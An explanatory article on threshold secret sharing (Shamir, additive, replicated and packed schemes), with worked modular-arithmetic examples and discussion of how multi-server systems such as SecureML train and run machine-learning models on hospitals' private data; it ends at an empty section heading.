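# Threshold secret sharing and its use in multi-server privacy-preserving machine learning

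## What problem does secret sharing solve in machine learning?

Threshold secret sharing is a cryptographic technique that splits a value into random-looking pieces, called shares, so that a set number of shares can rebuild the value but any smaller number reveals nothing about it. In multi-server privacy-preserving machine learning, people or organisations with private data send shares of it to several servers under separate control. The servers then train a predictive model, or run an existing one, without any single server being able to read the data. The technique helps when records would be more useful combined but the law or distrust keeps them separate.

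Suppose three hospitals want a model that predicts, from a patient's first two hours in intensive care, whether the patient will die within 48 hours, but none may show its records to the others or to a cloud company. Smajlović, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Secure distributed multiple imputation enables missing data inference for private data proprietors*, simulated this case by dividing a research database of intensive-care records among three imaginary sites. Only 305 records were complete, about 100 per site. A site that trained on its own complete records reached an accuracy of 0.70 and an AUC of 0.80. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) When the sites combined their records in hidden form and the computation also filled the gaps, the training set grew to 6,890 patients, accuracy rose to 0.77 and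 AUC rose to 0.88.

Some of that gain has nothing to do with sharing. The hospitals working alone did not fill in their missing data, although they could have done so without a partner, so the comparison mixes the benefit of more hospitals with the benefit of more usable records. The paper's headline claim that up to ten more high-risk patients would be correctly classified per 100 admissions can't be right, because fewer than four in 100 patients in the original sample died within 48 hours. The experiment does support the conclusion that secrecy reduced accuracy very little here, since the hidden computation scored within 0.006 of two unprotected versions on both measures.

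Dutch privacy rules stop hospitals from exchanging identifying patient data for research, so the national registry of weight-loss surgery could not follow a patient who had a first operation in one hospital and a second in another. Bruinsma, van Schuppen and colleagues (2025) linked the registry's records without exposing them in *Hospital Transfer Between Primary and Secondary Metabolic Bariatric Surgery in The Netherlands*. They searched 98,409 real surgical records and found 2,382 patients with both operations, 275 of whom had changed hospital. The study produced a count and a set of comparisons rather than a prediction model, but it still required data from more than one hospital.

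### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Hospitals and cloud companies already encrypt their records, but usually not during processing. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026) describes the usual cloud arrangement, in which data are encrypted on disk and on the network, then decrypted for processing. An ordinary processor needs the actual numbers to multiply them, so the records are readable in memory during that time, and an intruder or the cloud provider's privileged software may be able to read them. Training a model uses the same records repeatedly, so the exposure lasts as long as the training does.

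The hospitals could give all their data to a third party they all trust. *PrivDNN* (2026), a proposal for protecting neural networks, lists this option but notes that legal requirements can make such a party hard or impossible to find. Another option is federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own records and shares only updates to a common model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) presents it as a good fit for four hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model on their patients' health records.

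Federated learning keeps records at each site, but the intermediate results that sites share can reveal much of what the records contain. Some earlier methods for filling gaps in distributed medical data reveal each site's Gramian matrix, a table made by multiplying every pair of columns in the site's data, including each column with itself, and summing over patients. Smajlović and colleagues warn that this table can expose the private data completely if a site has no more patients than measured variables. If a site has only one patient, for example, the table's diagonal contains the square of each of that patient's measurements.

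Secure multi-party computation (MPC) protocols let several parties compute a result while learning nothing about each other's inputs beyond what the result reveals. The ISO/IEC standard *Information security — Secure multiparty computation* (2023) describes MPC as emulating a trusted third party: everyone gets the answer that such a party would have given, without needing one. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without stating their fortunes. If one has five million and learns that the other is richer, she also learns that the other has more than five million. MPC permits this because it follows from the answer and her own input.

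Secret sharing is one way to build MPC, and three other techniques also keep data hidden from the server that processes them. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data that it cannot decrypt. A garbled circuit, which also counts as MPC, is an encrypted circuit of logic gates that one party prepares and another evaluates without learning the values inside. Protected hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside an isolated region of the processor, so the data owner has to trust the chip instead of the cloud company's staff.

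### Who holds what, and who learns what

In a multi-party computation (MPC) system, data owners supply the private inputs, computing servers hold shares of those inputs and compute on them, and a recipient gets the result. One organisation can fill several of these roles, but ISO/IEC's standard requires at least two computing parties, because a single server that held everything needed to compute the result could also read the data.

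A small European pilot shows how the roles can fall in practice. Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation*, analysed the records of 48 cancer patients, half from a Munich clinic and half from one in Rome. Each clinic had a server and the university in Munich had a third. Every value lay in shares across all three. Neither clinic could see the other's patients, and the researcher at the university, who sent the commands, got back only aggregates such as medians and counts. The clinics were thus data owners and operators of computing servers at once. (Two of the three servers stood with one university and its own hospital, which is closer company than one would like for machines whose operators must not pool what they hold.)

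With more hospitals, it makes sense to separate the data owners from the servers that do the computing. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of MPC protocols, note that delay and network traffic often grow faster than the number of computing parties. But a few servers can work for any number of data owners, and Ballhausen and colleagues expect three to be enough however many clinics join. The hospitals then need to trust only that the servers' operators will not collude.

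Training and inference differ in what each party holds. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to fit example records. In private training the examples are secret, and usually the weights are too, because they are derived from the examples. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) set out the basic two-server arrangement, in which data owners distribute their private data between two servers that do not collude, and the servers train the model together.

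*Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Magara, Havemann and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for a medical problem where no single institution has enough patients. The model looks for disease-related cells that may make up as little as 0.01% of a sample. Each institution splits every measurement into two shares, sends one to each of two servers, and can then disconnect. A third machine, the helper, supplies random numbers that the servers use up in multiplying, and never holds readable data. The model's weights remain in shares throughout training. At the end, the servers rebuild only the agreed output, which in these experiments was a prediction or an accuracy score.

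Accuracy held up less evenly here than in the intensive-care study. On blood samples from 20 donors, some with a common viral infection, the protected model scored 0.727 and the ordinary one 0.721. But each test used only six donors, and scores varied by about 0.15 depending on how the donors were split, so a modest loss could easily go undetected. On a leukaemia task, the ordinary model scored a perfect 1.000 and the protected one 0.935. The models differ in more than secrecy, because Magara and colleagues also replaced the training algorithm and the final output function in the protected version with ones that take less work to compute on shares.

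Inference, the use of a trained model on new data, commonly involves two secrets with different owners. *PrivDNN* gives the example of a hospital that has too few samples to train its own model and wants to use someone else's. The hospital wants to keep its patients' data private, and the model's owner wants to keep the model private. Private inference is meant to protect both. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu et al., 2025) defines it as inference in which the model owner learns nothing about the input and the user learns nothing about the weights beyond what the final result reveals.

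There are two ways to arrange this. In the two-party version, which Zeng and colleagues mostly study, the hospital and the model owner do the computing themselves. Each holds one share of every intermediate value, and only the hospital gets the prediction. The hospital's computer has to stay connected and help compute each layer. In the outsourced version, the hospital sends shares of the patient's data and the model owner sends shares of the weights to separate servers, which do the computing. This reduces the hospital's work but requires it to trust more parties.

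MPC does not protect the result in either version or in training. If a trained model is released, somebody may be able to work out from its behaviour whether a particular patient was in the training data (membership inference), or reconstruct features of the records behind it (model inversion). Magara and colleagues exclude both attacks from what their system defends against. The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that the output depends very little on any one person's record. The survey *SoK* (2026), on combining differential privacy with encrypted joint training, makes the same distinction: cryptography keeps the inputs confidential, and differential privacy protects the output. Differential privacy also requires extra computation, and the noise reduces accuracy.

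### What the guarantee assumes about the servers

Every claim that "the servers learn nothing" comes with a description of the attacker, which specifies how many servers the attacker may control and what it may do with them. Cryptographers call a server corrupted when the attacker controls it.

A semi-honest server follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. Examples are a company that runs the agreed software correctly but keeps a copy of all the data that passes through, and an intruder who reads the machine's memory without changing anything. A malicious server may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false messages or stopping halfway. The malicious model is more realistic, as Zeng and colleagues say, but most research on private machine learning assumes semi-honest servers because the protocols are faster. Both medical prediction studies above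 make this assumption, so their guarantees do not cover an operator who alters the computation to cause a wrong prediction or extract data.

The corruption threshold, written t, is the largest number of servers that can pool their shares and still learn nothing. An honest majority means that fewer than half of the servers are corrupted, so at most one of three or two of five. Two-server protocols can't rely on an honest majority, because one corrupted server is already half, but they can still keep data secret from either server alone. Magara and colleagues describe their system as having an honest majority because they count the helper as a third machine and allow only one of the three to be corrupted. The two main servers could still read everything by pooling their shares, with or without the helper.

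How long a secret stays safe depends on the kind of arithmetic used by the servers that compute on shares. They work modulo a fixed number, so totals wrap around when they reach it, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 10, only the last digit of a sum is kept, so 8 + 5 becomes 3. Results below zero wrap the other way, so 2 − 5 becomes 7.

A hospital can hide the digit 7 by adding a random digit, say 5, and sending the result modulo 10, which is 2. Someone who sees only the 2 learns nothing about the secret, because each of the ten possible secrets matches exactly one random digit (a secret of 3, for example, matches 9), and all the random digits were equally likely. The modulus is essential because in ordinary arithmetic a total of 18 would reveal that both digits were 9. Real systems use the same method with a much larger modulus. Magara and colleagues use 2^64, roughly 18 billion billion, because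 64-bit processors already reduce results modulo that number.

Threshold secret sharing can provide information-theoretic security, which holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, because fewer shares than the threshold contain no information about the secret. Computational security holds only as long as nobody has the computing time or a method to solve a particular hard problem. The homomorphic encryption schemes most widely used for machine learning are computationally secure. Most of them depend on the difficulty of recovering a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error.

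A system can use shares that are secure in the stronger sense without being secure in that sense as a whole. The servers in the Munich–Rome pilot communicated over standard internet encryption, which is only computationally secure. If data owners send their shares over similar links, an eavesdropper who recorded all of them and broke the encryption years later could add up the shares to recover the data.

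## How can a secret be split so that only enough shares together reveal it?

Suppose eleven scientists want to keep their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) took this puzzle from a combinatorics textbook and replaced the locks with a short calculation.

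The numbers are so large because any five scientists must lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups of five can't lack the same key, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open every lock. Each group of five therefore needs its own lock, and eleven people form 462 such groups. Each scientist carries the key to every lock that stops a group they don't belong to. The other ten people form 252 groups of five, so each scientist carries 252 keys. The numbers of locks and keys grow exponentially as more scientists join.

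Shamir was mainly concerned with storing cryptographic keys. If a company keeps only one copy of a key, a single accident can destroy it, but each extra copy gives a thief another place to steal it from. Shamir's method can split the key into five pieces, any three of which rebuild it. The company can then lose two pieces and still recover the key, while a thief who steals two pieces learns nothing about it.

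### Hiding a number in a curve

Two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. More generally, exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or lower passes through any k points with different x-values. To make three shares sufficient, the data owner chooses a random parabola whose height at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each server the height at a different nonzero x. Any three servers can work out the parabola and find the secret, but two can't, because parabolas through their two points can have any height at zero.

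The calculation uses modular arithmetic, here with the prime number 31, so every value lies between 0 and 30. Suppose a hospital wants to share the number 7, a count of deaths on one ward, among five servers. It picks two random numbers, say 5 and 2, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 5x + 2x² (modulo 31).

Server 1 gets f(1) = 14 and server 2 gets f(2) = 25. For server 3 the formula gives 40, which becomes 9 modulo 31. Servers 4 and 5 get 28 and 20 in the same way. The hospital then deletes the 5 and the 2. The corruption threshold t is 2, and any t + 1 = 3 shares rebuild the secret. (Shamir writes k for the number of shares that rebuild it, so his k is 3 here.)

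To rebuild the secret, three servers multiply each share by a weight and add the results. The weights for servers 1, 2 and 3 are 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 14 − 3 × 25 + 1 × 9 = −24, which is 7 modulo 31.

These weights work for every parabola. They add up to 1, so the constant term is unchanged. The x terms contribute 3 × 1 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0 and the x² terms contribute 3 × 1 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 0, so both random numbers cancel out. In the general rule, Lagrange interpolation, server i's weight is the product of j/(j − i) over every other server j that takes part. For server 1 that is 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3. The weights depend only on which servers take part, so anyone can calculate them in advance.

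Some groups of servers have fractional weights. For servers 1, 3 and 5, the weights are 15/8, −5/4 and 3/8. Modulo 31, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 8 × 4 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 1. The weights become 29, 22 and 12, and 29 × 14 + 22 × 9 + 12 × 20 = 844, which is again 7 modulo 31. Shamir uses a prime modulus because every number except zero then has an inverse. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of holders.

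### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose servers 1 and 2 pool their shares, 14 and 25, and try to guess the secret. If the secret is s and the two random numbers are a and b, they know that

s + a + b = 14 and s + 2a + 4b = 25 (modulo 31).

Solving for the random numbers gives b = (s − 3)/2 and a = 14 − s − b, so each possible s matches exactly one pair. A secret of 7 requires a = 5 and b = 2, the pair the hospital used. A secret of 8 requires a = 19 and b = 18, and a secret of 0 requires a = 0 and b = 14. The hospital was equally likely to pick any of the 961 pairs, so the two shares fit all 31 secrets equally well. The security is information-theoretic because the servers can already list every possibility and have no reason to prefer one.

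The same argument works for any threshold. A group that is one share short can combine its shares with any guessed secret, and exactly one polynomial of the right degree passes through those points.

The servers may know something about the secret before they receive any shares. If the ward has only ten beds, for example, they may doubt that 25 patients died there. *Lecture 23* (Kalai, 2025), notes for an MIT cryptography course, defines secrecy in a way that allows for such knowledge. For any two possible secrets, the shares held by any group too small to recover the secret must have the same probability distribution. The shares of servers 1 and 2 meet this condition because the two servers are equally likely to receive each of the 961 possible pairs whatever the secret is, so they learn nothing new about the ward from their shares.

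The proof can fail if a program excludes zero from the random numbers or omits the modulus. The shares 14 and 25 fit a secret of 3 only if b = 0, which makes the curve a straight line, so a program that required a parabola would let servers 1 and 2 rule out 3. Without the modulus, server 2's share is the ordinary whole number s + 2a + 4b. The last two terms are always even, so server 2 could tell from its share of 25 alone that the secret is odd.

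### Adding secrets, adding holders and renewing shares

Servers can add two secrets without seeing either. Suppose a second hospital had 10 deaths and splits that number using the curve 10 + 4x + 7x². The five servers receive 21, 15, 23, 14 and 19. Each server adds its shares from the two hospitals, and the results modulo 31 are 4, 9, 1, 11 and 8. The first three results give 3 × 4 − 3 × 9 + 1 = −14, which is 17 modulo 31, the total number of deaths. This works because adding the heights of two curves at each point produces a third curve, whose height at zero is the sum of the two secrets.

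The servers didn't need to exchange any messages to do this. They can also multiply a secret by a public number on their own, with each server multiplying its share by that number. Tripling 14, 25 and 9 gives 11, 13 and 27, which rebuild to 21. The servers can therefore compute any weighted sum of secrets on their own if the weights are public. When the weights are secret too, as they usually are in private training, the servers have to multiply one secret by another, which requires communication.

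The modulus has to be larger than any result the servers might produce. If the two hospitals had 40 deaths between them, this example would report 9.

In one of Shamir's examples, a company signs cheques with a secret key and gives each executive a magnetic card holding one share. The signing machine can rebuild the key from any three cards, sign with it and then destroy it, so the whole key briefly exists in one place. Servers can go further by computing on the shares themselves, so they have to rebuild only the agreed result, not the private data.

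Shamir lists several other useful properties. A share is no larger than the secret. It can't be smaller either, because the last share needed must contain all the information missing from the earlier ones. New holders can join without any change to the existing shares, so a sixth server would get f(6) = 16. Three existing servers can compute that number without the data owner, because it is another weighted sum of their shares: 6 × 14 − 15 × 25 + 10 × 9 = −201, which is 16 modulo 31. They shouldn't pool their shares to do this because, as Kalai notes, a group that can rebuild the secret can also recover the whole polynomial, and with it everyone else's share. Instead, each pair of servers can agree on a random number, which one adds to its part of the sum and the other subtracts from its own. When the sixth server adds up the three disguised parts, the random numbers cancel out, and it learns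 only its own share. Removing a holder is harder, since it works only if the holder destroys the share.

Some holders can also be given more power by giving them more shares. In Shamir's company, the president could hold three points on the curve, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president could then sign cheques alone, and a vice-president would need one colleague. Likewise, an organisation that runs two of the five servers holds two shares and needs only one more to reveal the secret, whether or not this was intended.

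The holders can also replace all their shares without changing the secret by adding a sharing of zero. For example, the curve 6x + x² is 0 at x = 0 and gives the five servers 7, 16, 27, 9 and 24 modulo 31. Each server adds its number to its old share, so the new shares are 21, 10, 5, 6 and 13. The first three rebuild to 3 × 21 − 3 × 10 + 5 = 38, which is still 7. A thief who stole the old shares of servers 1 and 2, then broke into server 3 after the change, would calculate 3 × 14 − 3 × 25 + 5 = −28, which is 3 instead of 7. Those three shares together reveal nothing about the secret.

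Shamir recommended frequent changes of this kind, and in 1995 Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues developed the idea for long-lived secrets in *Proactive secret sharing*. An ordinary threshold scheme protects a secret only if the attacker breaks into fewer than k locations during the secret's entire lifetime, which may be too much to expect for records that remain sensitive for decades. If the holders renew their shares every week, the attacker has to break into k locations within one week. The servers can do this without the data owner. Each one creates its own random curve with height zero at x = 0, sends every other server its point, and adds up all the points it receives. The servers must also delete their old shares, and renewal doesn't help if the attacker has already collected k shares from the same week.

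George Blakley independently invented a threshold scheme and presented it at a conference in June 1979, a month after Shamir issued his paper as an MIT memo. Blakley's scheme makes the secret one coordinate of a point in space and gives each holder a plane through that point. Three planes meet at the point, but two meet in a line, along which the secret coordinate can take any value. A plane takes several numbers to describe, so the shares are larger than in Shamir's scheme, which became the more common choice.

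### Additive and replicated sharing

Shamir's scheme is inconvenient for machine learning because processors naturally calculate modulo 2^64, and the scheme doesn't work modulo a power of two, as Baccarini, Blanton and Yuan note in *Multi-Party Replicated Secret Sharing over a Ring*. Rebuilding the secret from servers 1 and 3 involves dividing by 3 − 1 = 2, which has no inverse modulo 2^64 because twice a whole number is always even and can never leave a remainder of 1. Secrecy also fails because server 2's share would again be the secret plus an even number, so even after reduction modulo 2^64 it would reveal whether the secret is odd or even.

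Additive sharing works with any modulus. To share 7 among three servers modulo 16, the data owner picks two random numbers, 12 and 9, and calculates the last share as 7 − 12 − 9 = −14, which is 2 modulo 16. The shares 12, 9 and 2 add up to 23, which is 7 modulo 16. Two servers together learn nothing about the secret, because the missing share hides it just as a single random digit hid the 7 modulo 10. This is true whichever server is missing because, as Kalai points out, the owner could pick any two of the shares at random and calculate the remaining one, and the result would have the same distribution. The same method works on single bits, where addition modulo 2 is XOR.

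Additive sharing gives the strongest secrecy for a given number of servers, since the secret is safe unless all of them collude. However, the secret cannot be recovered if any server loses its share. In the two-server system that Magara and colleagues built for medical data, for example, the institutions would have to send their data again if either server lost its shares.

Replicated sharing gives each piece to more than one server. With the pieces 12, 9 and 2, server 1 gets 12 and 9, server 2 gets 9 and 2, and server 3 gets 2 and 12. Any two servers hold all three pieces between them, but a single server always lacks one, which could have any value. *PraxiMLP* (2025), a system in which three servers train a small neural network, uses this arrangement. To rebuild a value, each server sends one piece to the next server, which adds it to the two it already has. If only server 1 should see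 the value, server 3 sends it the missing 2 and the other servers send nothing.

Adding two secrets again takes no communication, since each server adds the matching pieces. To add a public number such as 5, the servers must add it to only one of the three pieces, in both places where that piece is stored. Adding it to all three would raise the total by 15.

With more servers, the data owner creates one piece for every group of t servers and gives it to every server outside that group. The pieces play the same role as the locks on the scientists' cabinet. Eleven servers that should withstand any five colluding need 462 pieces, and each server stores 252 of them. At eight bytes per piece, one shared number takes up 2,016 bytes on each server, compared with 16 bytes when there are three servers and t is 1.

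Replicated sharing is still attractive for small groups because the arithmetic is fast. With three servers, Baccarini and colleagues found that their protocols modulo a power of two ran 10 to 33 times faster than equivalents modulo a prime, depending on the operation. With seven servers, some operations were still at least twice as fast. They expect people to use the method only with small numbers of servers. Zhou (2026), in *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training over Z2k*, considers it impractical for large groups because communication grows exponentially.

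Zhou instead adapts Shamir's scheme to power-of-two arithmetic by replacing single numbers with Galois ring elements, which are lists of d numbers modulo a power of two with their own multiplication rule. Lists of length d give 2^d points whose differences all have inverses. One of those points must hold the secret, so the scheme supports up to 2^d − 1 servers. Eleven servers need lists of four numbers, so a share takes 32 bytes if each number takes eight. That is four times the size of an ordinary Shamir share, but far smaller than the 2,016 bytes that replicated sharing needs.

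### Several secrets in one curve

A neural network involves millions of numbers, and if each has its own curve, every server must hold millions of shares. Packed sharing, which Matthew Franklin and Moti Yung introduced in 1992, puts several secrets on the same curve at different points. The curve 7 + 5x + 2x² has height 7 at x = 0 and height 7 − 5 + 2 = 4 at x = −1. A hospital could use it to share both 7 and 4, and the servers would hold the same five shares as before, 14, 25, 9, 28 and 20. Any three shares still determine the curve, so three servers can rebuild both secrets.

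Sharing two secrets with one curve lowers the corruption threshold, because the two secrets leave the hospital only one random choice. A single server still learns nothing, since its share fits all 961 possible pairs of secrets equally well. But if servers 1 and 2 pool their shares, 14 and 25, they can work out that the second secret equals three times the first, minus 17, modulo 31. That leaves 31 possible pairs. Either secret on its own could still be any number, but if the two servers learn one of them from somewhere else, they know the other as well.

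Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*. If a curve of degree d holds m secrets, d + 1 shares rebuild them all, but only d − m + 1 shares are certain to reveal nothing. For example, with eleven servers and a curve of degree five, any five servers can collude without learning anything if the curve holds one secret, but only three can if it holds three secrets. In the second case, four or five servers learn something about how the secrets are related, and six can rebuild them all.

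Zhang and colleagues use packing to reduce the messages that servers exchange when they run neural networks for image recognition. They pack numbers from within the same calculation because a user may have only one image, which rules out the simplest approach of processing several images at once. Their protocol sent up to 6.8 times less data in total and ran up to 1.8 times faster than an earlier protocol based on ordinary Shamir sharing. Part of that gain comes from weaker protection, because the packed version withstands fewer colluding servers when the total number of servers is the same.

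Zhou packs three secrets into a list of five numbers, where an earlier method needed seven, and shares the whole list with an ordinary curve. The corruption threshold stays the same, but each server stores five numbers for every three secrets.

### Comparing the schemes

Authors use the word "threshold" for two quantities. Kalai's t is the number of shares that rebuild the secret, while for Baccarini and colleagues t is the number of servers that can collude and still learn nothing. Kalai's 3-out-of-5 scheme and Baccarini and colleagues' (5, 2) scheme therefore give the same protection. In their survey *SoK*, De Viti and colleagues define t as the number of corrupted servers that a protocol can withstand, then use it for the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret. If the same t were both, the corrupted servers could rebuild the data.

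Shamir's original scheme let the owner choose how many shares to require, although the same survey describes plain Shamir sharing as requiring all n and treats the threshold version as a generalisation. Requiring all n is a special case with little practical appeal, since additive sharing gives the same protection with simpler arithmetic.

In the table, n is the number of servers and t is the corruption threshold. The failures column covers only rebuilding stored values. A calculation may need more servers online, especially when it multiplies secrets.

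| Scheme | Servers needed to rebuild | Servers that can collude and learn nothing | Numbers stored per server for each secret | Servers that may fail | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir | t + 1 | t | 1 | n − t − 1 | Modulo a prime, or Galois rings with larger shares |
| Additive | n | n − 1 | 1 | None | Any modulus, including 2^64 |
| Replicated, 3 servers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Any modulus, including 2^64 |
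| Replicated, 11 servers | 6 | 5 | 252 | 5 | Any modulus, including 2^64 |
| Packed Shamir, m secrets on a curve of degree d | d + 1 | d − m + 1 | 1/m | n − d − 1 | Modulo a prime |

Systems for private machine learning use many of these schemes, and shares from one can't be used directly in another. Martin Zbudila and colleagues, in a separate survey also titled *SoK*, propose conversions so that one calculation can combine several schemes. Some conversions need no messages between servers. If servers 1, 2 and 3 multiply their Shamir shares 14, 25 and 9 by the weights 3, −3 and 1, they get 11, 18 and 9 modulo 31. These add up to 38, which is 7 modulo 31, so they are additive shares of the same secret. Converting additive shares to Shamir shares does take messages, because each server has to split its additive share with a new curve and send the points to the others.

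## How do data owners hand their data to the servers?

Data owners could run an MPC protocol among themselves instead of using separate servers, with each hospital's computer as one party. Mohassel and Zhang considered this for SecureML but rejected it because every owner would have to stay connected until training ended, and because protocols that tolerate a corrupt majority among many parties are far less efficient than two-party ones.

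If 100 hospitals computed together and each sent a message to every other in each round, one round would take 9,900 messages, whereas two servers need only two. The servers' work depends on how much data there is, not on how many owners supplied it. To train a linear model once the data have arrived, each SecureML server sends about nd + (b + d)s numbers, where n is the number of records, d the number of measurements in each, b the number of records used per training step and s the number of steps. With 60,000 records of 784 measurements, steps of 128 records and two passes through the data, that comes to 47.9 million numbers, whether 60 hospitals sent 1,000 records each or 60,000 people sent one each.

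The owners must trust the servers not to collude. If all 100 hospitals compute together with a suitable protocol, a hospital's data stay secret even if the other 99 collude, whereas two colluding servers can read everything. Mohassel and Zhang allow the owners to run the servers themselves, so two rival groups of hospitals could each appoint one.

### Following one record

Before sending anything, the owners have to agree on the list of measurements, their order and their units. Nobody can inspect the pooled table to notice that one hospital reported temperatures in Fahrenheit and the others in Celsius.

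Suppose a hospital submits the record of a 64-year-old patient who had a temperature of 38.5 °C and survived. The hospital multiplies each value by 16 to turn the decimals into whole numbers, then does arithmetic modulo 2^16, or 65,536 (real systems mostly use 2^64).

| Measurement | Value | Whole number | Server 1's share | Server 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 64 | 1,024 | 8,790 | 57,770 |
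| Temperature | 38.5 | 616 | 51,203 | 14,949 |
| Died (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 30,417 | 35,119 |

The hospital draws server 1's column at random and subtracts it from the original numbers to get server 2's column. It sends each column to its server over an encrypted connection, because an eavesdropper who saw both could add them to recover the data. The hospital can then disconnect. It can also delete the patient's record, although it won't want to if it is still treating the patient. With additive shares, losing either server would then make the data unrecoverable. If the hospital does delete the record, it must also delete the random column, because a thief could add that column to server 2's share to recover the data.

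The servers add the new rows to their tables and train the model. Suppose the weight for temperature is split into the shares 40,000 and 25,548 at the end of training. Each server sends its share to the hospital, which adds them to get 12 modulo 65,536 and divides by 16 to get 0.75. The servers don't learn the weight, because neither sends its share to the other.

In Mohassel and Zhang's definition, each owner can receive a different output, and the servers can run further computations on the stored shares without the owners uploading their data again. But an owner who has gone offline can't veto a new computation, and so relies on at least one server to refuse any job that the owners didn't approve.

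Sometimes the output goes to a server instead. In *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data*, Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala (2026) had hospitals send three servers shares of their patients' gene-activity measurements, which the servers used to produce artificial patient data for other researchers to study. The servers sorted the hidden measurements into bins, counted the patients in each, and added random noise to the counts while they were still in shares. All three then sent their shares of the noisy counts to one server, which rebuilt the counts and generated the artificial data. The servers also revealed the average value in each bin, and since the protocol adds its noise to the counts, the formal protection doesn't obviously extend to those averages.

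### Cheaper and simpler uploads

A random share contains no information about the patient, so the hospital can send a short random seed in its place. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet specification for computing statistics on shares, uses 32-byte seeds, which a server can expand into as many random-looking numbers as it needs. For a record of 784 eight-byte numbers, the hospital would send one server 6,272 bytes and the other 32, which nearly halves the upload. The saving grows with more servers, since all but one can receive a seed.

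Seeds make the sharing computationally secure rather than information-theoretically secure, because an attacker with server 2's share and unlimited computing power could try every seed and keep those that produce a plausible patient record. The hospital needs a new seed for every record. If it used the same seed twice, server 2 could subtract one share from the other and learn the difference between the two records.

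Mohassel and Zhang also describe a way for the owner to upload to only one server. The hospital encrypts server 1's share with server 1's public key and sends it to server 2 along with server 2's own share. Server 2 then forwards the encrypted share, which it can't read, to server 1. The hospital must get the public key from a source other than server 2, which could otherwise supply its own key and read both shares. Server 2 can also discard records before server 1 receives its shares of them, so this method gives a malicious server more opportunity to interfere than two separate uploads do.

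### SecureML's guarantee

SecureML (2017) assumes a semi-honest attacker who controls any set of the data owners and at most one of the two servers. The attacker should learn only the data of the owners it controls and the final output. For example, if it controls hospitals 1 and 2 and one server, it learns nothing about hospital 3's patients beyond what the trained model reveals.

The formal definition, as in MPC generally, requires that the attacker learn no more than if a trusted third party had done the computation.

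That leaves a gap when there are few owners. For example, either of the two hospitals that added up their deaths could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's exact number. A trained model reveals much less per patient than a total of two numbers, but the same reasoning applies if the attacker controls every owner except one.

The definition says nothing about owners who send false data, because a semi-honest owner follows the protocol.

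### Letting the owners help

Before training, SecureML's servers prepare large quantities of correlated random numbers (multiplication triples), which they later use up when multiplying secrets. This preparation takes most of the time. On 60,000 records of 784 measurements each, logistic regression took 29 seconds in total, of which the online phase, after the preparation, took 8.9 seconds. A small neural network took about 21,000 seconds, of which the online phase took 653.

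An owner can produce the same random numbers with little computation by choosing them in the clear, splitting them into shares, and sending the shares along with its data. Mohassel and Zhang offer this as a faster variant, but it requires the stronger assumption that the attacker can control either one server or some of the owners, not both. The random numbers hide other values during training, so a server that obtained them from a colluding owner could uncover the model's weights in the middle of training and use them to learn something about other owners' records.

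It may be reasonable to assume that three hospitals under contract are not colluding with a server. That assumption is much less reasonable for a phone app that anyone can install, since the company running a server could sign up as a user.

Miao, Shi and colleagues, in *Client-Aided Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, extend this idea by having owners help during training itself. Because an owner knows its own records, it can do some calculations directly that the servers could do only on shares. Compared with SecureML, this made neural-network training three to four times faster, and linear regression 3.6 to 1,047 times faster depending on the network and settings. Like Mohassel and Zhang's variant, the protocol assumes that no server colludes with an owner. It also requires owners to be available while the servers train, which gives up one of the main attractions of outsourcing. Miao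 and colleagues also built a version that catches owners who cheat in these calculations, by having them do redundant work and checking part of it. That version took 2.6 to 5 times as long as the basic one, but was still much faster than SecureML's versions without owner help.

### Data divided by rows or columns

Hospitals that record the same measurements for different patients hold different rows of one table. The servers stack the rows they receive into a single dataset. In other cases the owners hold different columns. A hospital might have the laboratory results of 5,000 people, and an insurer might have their later claims. Each sends shares of its columns, and the servers place them side by side. SecureML works with either arrangement, and also with data already in shares from an earlier computation.

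When the hospital and the insurer hold different columns about the same people, they must first match their lists so that each row describes the same person in both halves. Otherwise, the servers will train on mismatched records without detecting the error. The two can match their lists with private set intersection, a protocol that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common while revealing nothing about the others. Both then know which people they share, which may itself be sensitive if, for example, the hospital is an addiction clinic.

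When the data are split by rows, owners can sometimes do part of the computation themselves and secret-share only summaries. In an earlier system for generating artificial data, each hospital counted its own patients and sent shares of the counts. Filienko and colleagues couldn't do this because their bins depend on how the values rank across all the hospitals, which no hospital can work out from its own patients. The hospitals therefore had to secret-share every measurement.

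The servers also learn the size of the table, because Mohassel and Zhang's preparation phase requires the number of records and measurements, or an upper limit on them. Owners who want to keep their number of patients secret can add dummy rows, but this requires extra computation.

### What stops an owner from submitting nonsense?

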